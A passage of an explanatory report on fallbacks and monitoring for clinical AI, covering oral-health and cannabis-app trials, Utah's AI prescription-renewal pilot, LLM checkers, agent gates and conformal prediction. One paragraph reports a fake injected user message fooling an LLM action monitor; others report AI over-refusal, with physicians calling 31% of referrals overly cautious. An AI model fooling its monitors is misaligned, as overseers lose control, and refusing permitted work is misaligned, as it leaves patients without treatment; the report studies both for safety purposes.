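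When an automatic check failed, the system emailed the people responsible, describing the error and whether a fallback had run. In Oralytics, staff also looked at a dashboard every day and checked the red limits manually. MiWaves automated those checks and sent staff a daily summary of how often each participant had received a prompt over the past week. In both trials, the algorithm's developers found the causes of errors, fixed them and recorded the details.

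### The fallbacks step by step

Oralytics prepared for failures before they happened:

1. Every morning, the server builds a schedule of prompts for each participant's remaining days in the trial. Today's two decisions use the current rule and the latest data. Decisions for the next 13 days use the current rule with the last known brushing record, and assume that the person has not opened the app. Later decisions send a prompt with probability 0.5.
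2. If the server cannot build the schedule normally, it makes every decision in it with probability 0.5.
3. The phone downloads the new schedule when the participant opens the app. If no new schedule arrives, the phone follows the last one it stored.
4. If a data point is missing or malformed, the server stores what it has but leaves that point out of the weekly update.

The stored schedule becomes less personalized as it ages. A phone that has received nothing for two weeks sends each prompt with a 50% chance. The schedule also covers people who don't open the app, so the server assumes that users haven't opened it.

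MiWaves had no stored schedule. It relied on a program called the backend controller, which passes data and decisions between the app and the algorithm:

1. At each decision, the controller asks the algorithm whether to send a prompt.
2. If the algorithm gives no answer, the controller sends a prompt with probability 0.5.
3. If the daily update fails, the algorithm keeps using its last valid rule until an update succeeds.

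A phone with a stored schedule can keep sending prompts while every server is down, but the MiWaves fallback needs a working controller. According to *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, the controller ran on the same machine as the algorithm and shared its memory. One fault could therefore disable both the algorithm and its fallback.

### Why the probability has to be known

The trials were also meant to show whether prompts work. The University of Michigan's *MiWaves* page describes the method, a micro-randomised trial, in which software re-randomises each participant at every decision. Researchers can then compare what happens after a prompt with what happens without one, and see whether the difference depends on the time or the person's situation.

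A learning algorithm complicates the comparison because it sends more prompts in some situations than in others. Suppose a prompt always adds 10 seconds of brushing. The algorithm makes 100 decisions about people who brush for 60 seconds without a prompt and 100 about people who brush for 120 seconds without one. It sends prompts with probability 0.8 to the first group and 0.2 to the second.

| | Prompt sent | No prompt |
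|---|---|---|
| Poor brushers | 80 decisions, 70 seconds | 20 decisions, 60 seconds |
| Good brushers | 20 decisions, 130 seconds | 80 decisions, 120 seconds |
| Simple average | 82 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Average weighted by 1 ÷ probability | 100 seconds | 90 seconds |

The simple averages make prompts look harmful because most prompts went to poor brushers. To correct this, researchers weight each result by 1 divided by the probability of the action the software took. Each of the 20 prompts to good brushers then counts five times, and each of the 80 prompts to poor brushers counts 1.25 times. The weighted averages differ by 10 seconds, which is the true effect.

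This correction needs a recorded probability for every decision, including those made during a fault. With the random fallback, that probability is 0.5 and the weight is 2. If staff had chosen by hand who got a prompt during an outage, nobody could calculate the weights. The correction also fails if the probability of an action is zero, which is one reason for the limits of 0.2 and 0.8.

Researchers must also keep the data that the algorithm used for each decision. HeartSteps, an app that encourages physical activity, sometimes estimated step counts because the real ones arrived late. *Reproducible workflow* reports that the real counts later overwrote the estimates, so researchers could no longer reconstruct some of the algorithm's decisions.

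Randomisation can also be part of an app's normal operation. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes ADAPT, a planned trial with 150 cardiac rehabilitation patients. Its software will randomise activity suggestions with probability 0.5 for an initial period before it starts learning.

### What went wrong during the trials

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) lists the faults that triggered a fallback in Oralytics.

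| Fault | Dates | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's service crashed | November 16–17 and January 24–25 | 23, then 24 | Schedule stored on the phone |
| Algorithm could not read its database | October 30, November 17 and February 21 | 1, 1 and 5 | Random choice |
| Data on app use missing or malformed | November 25–30 and December 15–16 | 1 each time | Data left out of learning |

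The two crashes affected the most people. Together they covered 94 participant-days, about 1.7% of the trial, and the stored schedules kept prompts going throughout. One of the data faults arose as more participants joined, because the algorithm sent more requests than the controller would accept and the controller began to ignore them. The developers never found out why the algorithm lost its database connection.

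The automatic checks missed another fault. Early in the trial, staff saw on the dashboard that very few participants had prompts scheduled. The algorithm was working, but the controller had sent some phones blank schedules because it did not wait long enough to collect everyone's. The stored-schedule fallback would not help if a phone treated a blank schedule as the newest one. Engineers fixed the fault the next business day.

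Oralytics also permanently lost data from 7 of its 79 participants (9%) when an engineering fault saved their records incorrectly and made them unusable. The red grade exists to prevent this kind of loss.

MiWaves recruited through social media, and on the first day staff removed some participants who turned out to be fraudulent. Nobody passed the removals on to the algorithm, so its list of participants no longer matched the controller's, and one participant received the decision meant for another. The developers corrected the mismatch within a day and added a check on which participants were active.

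Twice during the MiWaves trial, the cloud computer ran so low on memory that the controller malfunctioned and the algorithm and its database crashed. One crash interrupted a daily update, so the algorithm restarted with its previous rule and updated successfully the next day. The team added memory and a new red check that emailed developers when memory use was high. The check fired once later in the trial, and the developers added more memory before another crash could occur.

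The grades can understate how a fault affects a participant. Trella and colleagues discuss the blank schedules as a green fault because the algorithm was working, even though some people had no prompts scheduled. They grade the mix-up between participants as yellow. Such a mix-up hardly matters with prompts, but giving one patient another's drug dose would be an emergency. A hospital that borrows this scheme should grade each fault by what it could do to the patient, whichever component caused it.

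### Bad decisions that pass every check

Neither trial's algorithm breached a red limit on the number of prompts or their probabilities. This is limited evidence of safety, because the formula for the probabilities cannot produce a value outside 0.2 to 0.8, so that check could only catch a software error. The weekly limits in Oralytics were also very wide. If a coin toss decided every prompt, a participant would get 14 prompts in a week, or none, about once in 8,000 weeks.

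The weekly limits in MiWaves were much tighter. If coin tosses decided the prompts, a participant would cross one of the limits in about 1.3% of weeks, or about six false alarms for 122 people over four weeks. There were none, which is a little surprising. The algorithm may have spread its prompts more evenly than coin tosses would, or the check may have been less sensitive than described.

Trella and colleagues define yellow faults as technological failures, such as malformed data, and exclude problems of logic, such as a bad starting rule or dataset shift. An algorithm that learns incorrectly from well-formed data would therefore not trigger a yellow alert, and its prompts could easily stay within the red limits.

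MiWaves had a similar fault. If a participant travelled to another time zone and missed a self-report, the algorithm could store the wrong time of day (morning or evening) for that person and use it in later decisions. Those decisions would have looked normal. The developers found the problem because the controller was also returning empty or duplicate data, and it might otherwise have lasted much longer.

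During the trial, the researchers could not tell whether the algorithm was learning a real effect. After Oralytics ended, Trella, Zhang and colleagues simulated it 500 times for each of several situations, assuming that prompts had no benefit in that situation. One was a morning decision about whether to prompt a poor brusher who had received many prompts and had not opened the app. The estimated benefit of a prompt in this situation had risen over time in the real trial, but it rose in much the same way in the simulations, so the apparent learning was probably chance. For similar people in the evening who had received fewer prompts, the benefit appeared to be real.

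*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) states that researchers can validate an algorithm of this kind only after the trial. Staff could still run a rougher check during the trial. Because the probabilities of sending a prompt are known, they could compare weighted outcomes with and without prompts every few weeks and pause the prompts if people seemed to do worse with them. With so few participants, this check would detect only a large harm.

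MiWaves rewards its algorithm for engagement, on the assumption that people who engage more will use less cannabis. If that is wrong, the algorithm could get better at holding people's attention without helping them, and no monitor would flag the problem. The trial's main outcomes would not reveal it either, because Syfrah's copy of the registration lists them as the share of participants who downloaded the app and the share who rated it positively.

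A larger Oralytics trial may provide more evidence about benefit and harm. Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors* lists a planned enrolment of 230 people between January 2026 and September 2027. This trial has a control group that receives ordinary instruction and standard feedback, according to Veeva's *personalized digital coaching for oral hygiene adherence randomized controlled trial*. The algorithm will also adjust the timing, frequency and content of prompts, which will create more ways for a valid decision to be unhelpful.

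### A coin toss for a prompt and for a drug

A random choice is an acceptable fallback in these apps because both options are safe. Missing one reminder to brush does little harm, and the next decision comes within a day. Too many prompts can annoy people until they ignore them or leave the trial, but a few days of sending prompts with a probability of 0.5 is well within what participants receive anyway.

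Drug doses are different because errors can add up before anyone corrects them. Suppose an insulin pump could no longer use its algorithm and instead chose at random each hour, with equal odds, between no insulin and twice the usual rate. The average dose would be right, but in any four-hour period the patient would have a one-in-16 chance of getting a double dose every hour. For the earlier example patient, who needs 0.8 units an hour, that would lower glucose by 160 mg/dL. Because a drop like this could kill, pumps return to a preset rate instead.

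Drug trials choose at random only among treatments that doctors consider acceptable for the patient. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues similarly argue that if an action such as giving a drug could have side effects, the patient's current state must restrict which actions a learning algorithm can choose. The algorithm could then choose at random between two doses, provided both were safe for that patient at that moment.

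That restriction depends on knowing the patient's state. In Oralytics, the random fallback ran when the algorithm could not read the data describing the participant. If the same failure happened in software that chooses drug doses, the software could not determine which doses were safe. It would need either a dose that a clinician had already approved for use without current data, or a clinician to take over.

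## Language models that advise patients or renew prescriptions

A language model generates text piece by piece from patterns learned in very large collections of writing. Companies now use these models to answer patients' medical questions, and one in Utah recommends whether to renew a prescription. These systems are harder to monitor than a detector that reports "bleed" or "no bleed", because a model can word the same correct advice in hundreds of ways, and one reply can state a correct fact, give a wrong dose and omit a warning.

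### How a renewal request moves through the Utah system

Doctronic, a US company, runs the renewal software under a 12-month agreement with Utah. The agreement dates from January 6, 2026 (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions. But Utah waived its requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

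The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the rules. An attached list names 192 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers.

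A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
2. The software checks the patient's pharmacy history through Surescripts, a prescription data network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, a physician takes the case.
3. The software asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
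4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal. If they conflict, are too complex or suggest a complication, a physician takes the case.
5. The pharmacist sees that an AI system produced the renewal and can refer it to a physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.

The fallback is weaker when the first step fails. If the software cannot identify the patient or read the prescription, it tells the user that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support. This does little for a patient who is about to run out of medication, because the request never reaches anyone who can prescribe.

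Physician review of the software's decisions becomes lighter in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase with lighter review, in which the company checks 10% of cases. The agreement requires every case to be checked, which would mean about 1,000 patients' renewals instead of about 100.

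In the first phase, a physician can stop a bad renewal. From the second phase on, the patient may have taken the drug before anyone reviews the decision, so the review mainly measures how often the software errs. If 10 of 1,000 monthly renewals were unsafe in the third phase, a 5% sample would miss all 10 about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. The first phase is also short, so even if physicians found no dangerous decision among 250 patients, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

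### Results from the first five months

The state published the first results in May 2026, covering five months of the first phase. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the software did not recommend renewal and referred the case for clinical reasons, physicians called 31% of the referrals "overly cautious".

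Converting these percentages to counts shows where the disagreements fall. The last two rows assume that every case without a recommendation was a clinical referral.

| Per 100 requests | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first physician agreed | 66 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Renewal recommended, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| Renewal not recommended, physician agreed | 19 |
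| Renewal not recommended, physician thought this too cautious | 9 |

The method behind the 97% figure favored the software. The second physician saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. A renewal that the first physician wrongly approved still counted as a success. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered, so they could not notice an abnormal kidney test that the software had never obtained.

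The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, states that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging for ordinary cases, but two doctors given the same incomplete information can agree and both be wrong. The state has since commissioned an independent evaluation.

After about three months, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. A licensed clinician had to authorise every renewal, so the lack of reported serious incidents reflects the software and clinician together and is only weak evidence of how safe the software would be alone.

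This distinction is central to the dispute over the trial. In April 2026, 11 of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the trial was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision. In June, the American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to the plan to remove that review later, arguing that agreement rates alone do not show that the software is safe to use independently. The state's reply defends the first phase, but the college's objection concerns the later ones, and the results so far cannot settle that objection.

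Utah has approved more trials. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's software is allowed to write patients' first prescriptions for acne drugs, with three stages of physician review. A first prescription is harder to check than a renewal because there is no earlier decision by a doctor to compare it with. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new trials, one for refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans.

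Another company, Legion Health, plans to have AI renew some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients (Constantin, 2026, *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*). Limiting the software to stable patients is sensible, but it requires a way to notice when someone stops being stable. Patients' own reports may not reveal the change, since someone who is becoming manic may say they feel better than ever.

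### Asking the same question ten times

A system can detect a doubtful answer by having the model answer the same question several times. The model chooses its words partly at random, so even a stable answer can vary in wording. If the meaning changes, the system can withhold the answer and send the question to a person.

Semantic entropy measures how much the meaning varies. Suppose a patient who takes apixaban, a blood thinner, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. Out of ten answers, six advise against ibuprofen because it raises the risk of bleeding, three call a short course fine, and one tells the patient to stop apixaban first. The groups make up 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of the answers. With *p* as each group's share, the entropy is

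−Σ *p* ln *p* = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy when the calculation uses natural logarithms. The score is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if no two do. The system must group answers by meaning, because if it compared only the text, ten differently worded versions of the same good advice would also score 2.30.

With a threshold of 0.5 nats, the system would withhold the ibuprofen answer. It would accept a nine-to-one split, which scores 0.33, even if the nine answers were wrong. The score also depends on how the answers are grouped, and another model usually groups them. That model might put "avoid ibuprofen" and "avoid taking ibuprofen for long" in the same group, although the second could lead the patient to take it for a few days.

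The method fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Suppose a hospital doctor halved a patient's dose last week, but the pharmacy history still shows the old prescription. The model may recommend the old dose in all ten answers. There is then only one group, with a share of 1, and because the logarithm of 1 is 0, the dangerous answer gets an entropy of 0, the best possible score. Taking more samples would not help, since the model would not have the new dose for any of them.

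### A second model as checker

A second model can check whether the first model's answer is safe to release. Doctronic's proposal includes an automated review of this kind for every patient conversation. A checker with better information or different training can catch mistakes that the first model makes consistently. But like the five models that check the brain-haemorrhage detector, the checker may miss the same errors as the model it checks.

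*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design for answering patients' questions. A small model first sorts the question into one of six risk categories and looks for signs that the patient is vulnerable, such as pregnancy. If important facts are missing, it asks multiple-choice questions about them. Fixed rules turn the results into instructions, such as "do not prescribe", for GPT-4o-mini, which writes the answer.

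Two checkers then score the draft. One rates the harm the patient could suffer by following it, on a scale inspired by ISO 14971, an international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The other rates the risk that the draft contains false or inconsistent claims. The system releases the draft only if both scores are 2 or lower, and otherwise revises or blocks it. Both checkers run on the same model, Llama 3.1, so they may share weaknesses.

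Nasarian and colleagues tested the system on three published question sets, two about unsafe advice and one about invented medical claims. The system performed better than GPT-4o-mini alone on all three and averaged 13.8 seconds per question. No patients used it. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so adding the checks to a current model might help less.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to score safety. A woman who is six months pregnant asks whether she can take aspirin. The answer from GPT-4o-mini alone is to consult her healthcare provider, with a note that doctors may recommend low doses for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication, and that higher doses are usually unwise. Nasarian and colleagues class this as a high-risk answer that prescribes medication. The guarded answer is to consult her obstetrician or midwife, with a note that aspirin is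 sometimes used in specific circumstances and can pose risks.

The first answer is arguably better because it is accurate, also sends her to a professional, and explains why a doctor might have prescribed aspirin. A woman who already takes aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia could read the vaguer answer and stop taking it. A checker that scores only the harm from following advice will favour answers that contain little advice, so a fair test must also count useful information the system left out.

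Users can also manipulate a checker that reads their text. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) cites a research system in which a language model scored each action proposed by an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in several steps. A person had to approve any action that scored 3 out of 10 or higher. When testers inserted a fake message from the user, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the action scored below 3.

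Outside testers found weaknesses in Doctronic's system when they attacked it, and a patient who badly wants a drug has a reason to try something similar. The state nevertheless concluded that the system's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. These safeguards include hard stops that prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances without authorisation.

### The patient's record and fixed rules

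Comparing an answer with the patient's record can catch mistakes that repeated sampling misses, if the record contains the relevant fact. Doctronic's software uses pharmacy history, which shows which drugs a patient has received. A full health record also contains test results, blood pressure readings, diagnoses and hospital letters. It might show that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, or that a doctor has stopped a drug that still looks active in the pharmacy data.

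The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain the full record. The strictest option would allow an AI renewal only if the company could retrieve the record or the patient accepted a free remote appointment. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to do one or the other and document why any patient declines.

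One reason the office gave was that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory tests. Yet the same memorandum proposes requiring current test results before the software renews apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting. It also proposes a blood test for people taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug. All four drugs were on the list, so the list did not remove the need for test results as fully as the office assumed.

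Fixed rules are easier to predict than a model's judgement. For the three drugs that reduce clotting, the office wants the software to ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, black stools, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned procedures. If the patient answers yes to any of these, a physician would have to decide on the renewal. Patients would also need to see a physician after about 90 days and then twice a year. The office recommended removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. The later slides for the medical board report that one drug has been removed but do not name it.

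Such rules work only if patients understand the questions. Few people know the word "melena", the medical term for black stools caused by bleeding, but most can say whether their stools look black and sticky.

The response also has to match the symptom. A physician can deal with mild bruising later that day, but someone on a blood thinner who develops sudden weakness or confusion may be bleeding into the brain. The software should tell that person to call an ambulance before it does anything about the renewal. A rule that only refers the case to a physician would correctly stop the renewal but could leave the patient waiting in a queue.

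Medical examinations are a poor test of whether a model will recognise such cases. In results that Nasarian and colleagues cite from PatientSafeBench, one of their three question sets, models that could pass professional examinations often failed to meet safety standards when patients asked vague questions. Examination questions state the important symptoms, but a patient may write only that they feel odd and want their usual tablets. A test of emergency rules should therefore include such messages and check whether the software asks a follow-up question.

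### Systems that act through several steps

An agent may retrieve a record, calculate a risk, draft an order and send it. Errors can arise between these steps even when each step works. For example, the agent might calculate the risk correctly but from last year's test result. Two proposals from 2026 address this problem, but neither has been tested on patients.

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a harness, a layer of software between AI tools and patient care. Before the harness will run a tool, someone must register the tool and list its intended patients, permitted inputs, units, known failures and fallback. The harness blocks any request outside that scope. For example, it would not pass a CT scan to a screening tool if the scanner settings were outside the range the developers had validated.

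The example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. One tool uses a routine CT scan to estimate the patient's risk of the disease. If the risk is high, three others run in parallel to educate the patient, support the diagnosis and estimate the risk of fracture. A fifth proposes treatment, which a clinician accepts, changes or rejects. The permitted order of steps is set in advance, so a language model cannot change the sequence.

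The fixed order also lets designers decide in advance what happens when a step fails. If the fracture tool does not respond in time, the harness records a timeout and follows a fallback or sends the case for review. If two tools disagree, the harness must try to resolve the conflict instead of averaging their answers. Designers also set how long each result stays valid, which would stop the treatment tool from using an old bone scan. If clinicians repeatedly reject a tool's results, the harness can restrict or suspend that tool.

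Xu and colleagues present this as a specification and do not claim the nine tools in their example already work together. They recommend running the harness silently first, to record how often its safeguards trigger and where it disagrees with clinicians. They also warn that a technically correct safeguard can fail if it produces too many alerts.

Under Zabolotnii's Runtime Assurance Contracts, an agent that is about to act must first pass several yes-or-no checks, called gates. The gates check that the action is permitted, the patient's data are up to date, the log is complete, the software component is approved for the task, a qualified reviewer is available if needed, and any earlier failure has been resolved. An unknown result counts as a failure. If a medication list is out of date, the agent must refresh it, and a clinician may then have to approve the order. The approval lapses if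 the data or the order changes before the agent acts.

The alternative is to add the risks into one score and block the action when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose an outdated medication list adds 0.4, an unapproved component 0.3 and an incomplete log 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. An order based on an outdated list but with no other problems scores 0.4 and goes ahead, even though the outdated list alone should have stopped it.

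Zabolotnii proves that, if each risk is either present or absent and can occur alone, the two methods always agree only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. In the example, a threshold of 0.3 would let any single fault block the order, as the gates do. With any higher threshold, at least one fault would not block the order on its own.

He compared the methods on 174 constructed cases in which an agent proposed changes to computer files. With example weights, the scoring method allowed 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked and all 24 that needed review. After he tuned the threshold using the correct answers, the scoring method matched the gates in every case. The advantage of gates is therefore that no one has to choose the right threshold beforehand.

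In a second test, a model from another company generated 124 new cases without access to the checks. The gates and the tuned score each allowed 35 of the 79 faulty actions (44%) because no check existed for those faults. For a hospital, finding out which faults its checks cannot detect may matter more than choosing how to combine their results.

### When refusing does harm

A system that refuses whenever it is unsure may leave patients without treatment. The Utah office raises this objection to requiring full health records, citing an estimate that 22.1% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Many of them might be unable to supply a record. The office also cites research linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

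That figure overstates what easier renewals could achieve, because people also stop taking medicines over cost, side effects or forgetfulness. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting the prescription, including cost, causes about 30% of the problem. After three months, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. The objection is still reasonable, but nobody has shown how many missed doses the software prevents.

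Refusals also create work for reviewers. If the early results held for 1,000 requests a month, the software would decline to recommend renewal in 280, and physicians would consider up to 87 of those refusals unnecessary. In the third phase, the monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals would add only 36 to 72 cases. Most of the physicians' work would come from these refusals, and a long queue would delay patients who do need a physician.

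Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can adjust the software to approve more renewals. This would reduce the queue, but it could also let through some cases that the software was right to refuse. The change would be safer if physicians kept reviewing the newly approved kinds of case before the pharmacy receives them, until they had reviewed enough to estimate how many are unsafe.

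To deal with overloaded reviewers, Zabolotnii treats their capacity as one of the gates. Human review counts as a safeguard only if a qualified person can finish it by the deadline. If nobody can, the agent must wait or stop and may never approve the action automatically. This prevents a full queue from leading to careless approval, but it does not help a patient who runs out of tablets while the agent waits.

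Utah already has a fallback for that patient. State rules let a pharmacist supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval if the patient currently takes the drug and the pharmacy has it on file. The pharmacist can supply 30 days' worth or the amount last dispensed. Like an insulin pump's preset rate, the refill continues the usual treatment for a limited time, and both can prolong harm if the usual dose is what is harming the patient.

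The fallback should depend on why the software refused the renewal. If the software could not read a label or the review queue was full, an emergency refill is usually safer than a gap in treatment. If a patient taking apixaban reports black stools, another 30 days of tablets could worsen the bleeding, but stopping the drug could allow a clot to form. That patient needs a physician the same day, and the software should give the physician the symptom, the drug and the time of the last dose.

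## Statistical guarantees on errors and on drift

The thresholds in the earlier cases came largely from judgement. Radiologists advised on the cut-offs for the brain-scan monitor, hospitals pick their own sepsis thresholds, and the 0.5 nats in the apixaban example was an arbitrary choice. A hospital using such a threshold can count the errors afterwards but has no guaranteed limit on them beforehand. A confidence score, which is often too high, doesn't provide one either.

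Conformal prediction and related methods use past cases to set the threshold so that errors stay below a limit the hospital chooses. This guarantee holds with a finite number of past cases and for any model, however poor its confidence scores, but it depends on how the past cases relate to the new ones.

### A threshold from 99 past cases

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction, the most widely used version of conformal prediction. It requires a trained model and *n* past cases with confirmed diagnoses that were not used in training. The hospital also chooses *a*, the error rate it will tolerate.

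1. For each past case, calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means the model was badly wrong.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at rank (*n* + 1) × (1 − *a*), rounded up to a whole number.
3. For a new patient, give each possible diagnosis a score in the same way, and list every diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

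With 99 past cases and a tolerated error of 10%, the rank is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, although nobody knows yet which diagnosis is correct. Suppose the new case and the past cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Then the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% probability of taking one of the first 90 places, which are the places no higher than the threshold, so the list contains the correct diagnosis with a probability of 90%. In general this probability, called coverage, is the threshold's rank divided by *n* + 1, which is at least 1 − *a*.

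The proof does not assume that the model is accurate. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that the result holds even for a very poor model and a small sample. A poor model produces longer lists, and one that guesses at random meets the guarantee by listing nearly every diagnosis. The number of past cases still limits how low the tolerated error can usefully be set. For a tolerated error of 1%, a hospital needs at least 99 past cases, because with fewer the required rank is higher than *n* and every list must contain every diagnosis.

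### From a list of diagnoses to a fallback

Suppose a model considers three causes of breathlessness and the 90th smallest score is 0.75. A diagnosis then goes on the list if the model gives it a probability of at least 25%.

| Patient | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Blood clot in the lung | List | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 8% | 4% | Pneumonia | System gives its answer |
| B | 56% | 36% | 8% | Pneumonia, heart failure | Clinician decides |
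| C | 40% | 33% | 27% | All three | Clinician decides |

Under the fallback rule, any list with more than one diagnosis goes to a clinician. An empty list, which can occur when the threshold is low, should also go to a clinician.

Under this rule, more than 10% of single diagnoses can be wrong, because the guarantee covers all lists together and allows 100 misses in 1,000 patients. If 600 patients get a single diagnosis and the longer lists nearly always contain the right one, almost all of the misses fall among those 600, and about 17% of the answers that bypass the clinician would be wrong.

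*AI-Assisted Nutrition Estimation and Exercise Support for Integrated Lifestyle Management* reports a test of software that identifies dishes in photographs for people with diabetes. The software lists the candidate dishes for each photograph, and a dietitian reviews any photograph with more than one. With a 90% target, the lists contained the correct dish for 384 of 420 images (91.4%) and averaged 1.24 dishes. But the model's first choice alone was correct for 396 images, so at least 12 lists omitted a correct first choice. A 90% target is too loose for a model that is already right 94% of the time. A 98% target would make more sense, though it would lengthen the lists and give the dietitian more work.

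Long lists can also contain implausible options. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compares the lists with labels from several experts for each image of cervical cells. The lists reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones. A clinician who repeatedly has to rule out unlikely suggestions may stop reading the lists.

The right response to an ambiguous list depends on the decision. For a model that predicts whether lung cancer treatment will work, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC* recommends closer monitoring or more tests. It advises against changing treatment because of an ambiguous list, which shows only that the measurements are not enough to predict the response. When a model cannot predict whether bacteria will resist an antibiotic, a laboratory test usually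 can, but the patient may not be able to wait for the result. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* therefore includes broad-spectrum antibiotics among its fallbacks, for cases where delay increases the risk of death. The same review cites a study in which conformal prediction marked 12.5% of cases as uncertain, which caught half of the model's errors and left the other half without a warning.

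### Averages over patients and over samples

Coverage is an average across patients, so it can be high even if the method always fails for one group. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. If the lists always contain the right answer for the first group and never for the second, overall coverage is exactly 90%. If the smaller group were children, a hospital would meet a 90% target even though no child's list contained the right answer.

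A hospital can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each group. *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting* (2026) cites a study of skin images in which this approach maintained coverage across demographic groups. Each group then needs its own past cases, so dividing 99 cases among ten groups leaves only about ten for each.

Separate thresholds for each diagnosis matter even more when the dangerous diagnosis is rare. If 2% of patients have cancer, a system with 95% overall coverage could leave cancer off the list of possible diagnoses for every patient who has it. Setting one threshold from past patients with cancer and another from past healthy patients rules this out. No method can guarantee the same coverage for every individual patient without further assumptions.

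The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of past cases the hospital might have drawn. In practice, a hospital draws one set, uses it to fix the threshold and keeps that threshold for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) measured how much coverage varies from set to set in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*. Their model sorted microscope images of colon tissue into nine types, with a coverage target of 90%. When they set the threshold from only ten cases, 19% of the sets produced coverage below 85%.

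This matches the theory. With ten cases, the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage falls below 85% only if all ten scores lie in the lowest 85% of the score distribution, which has a probability of 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Kladny and colleagues found that the shortfall disappeared with 200 cases.

With the 99 cases in the worked example, true coverage usually lies between 83% and 95%, and the chance that it is below 85% is about 6%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. A hospital that can collect only a few dozen confirmed cases of a disease should not describe its lists as 90% reliable.

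### When new patients stop resembling old ones

Exchangeability fails under dataset shift, so a threshold based on Michigan's patients in 2019 would have carried no guarantee in April 2020. It can also fail without a dramatic event when data points are related. For example, twenty scans of one patient are not equivalent to scans of 20 patients. Dolin and colleagues point out that hospital data contain many such links, over time, within sites and through shared treatments.

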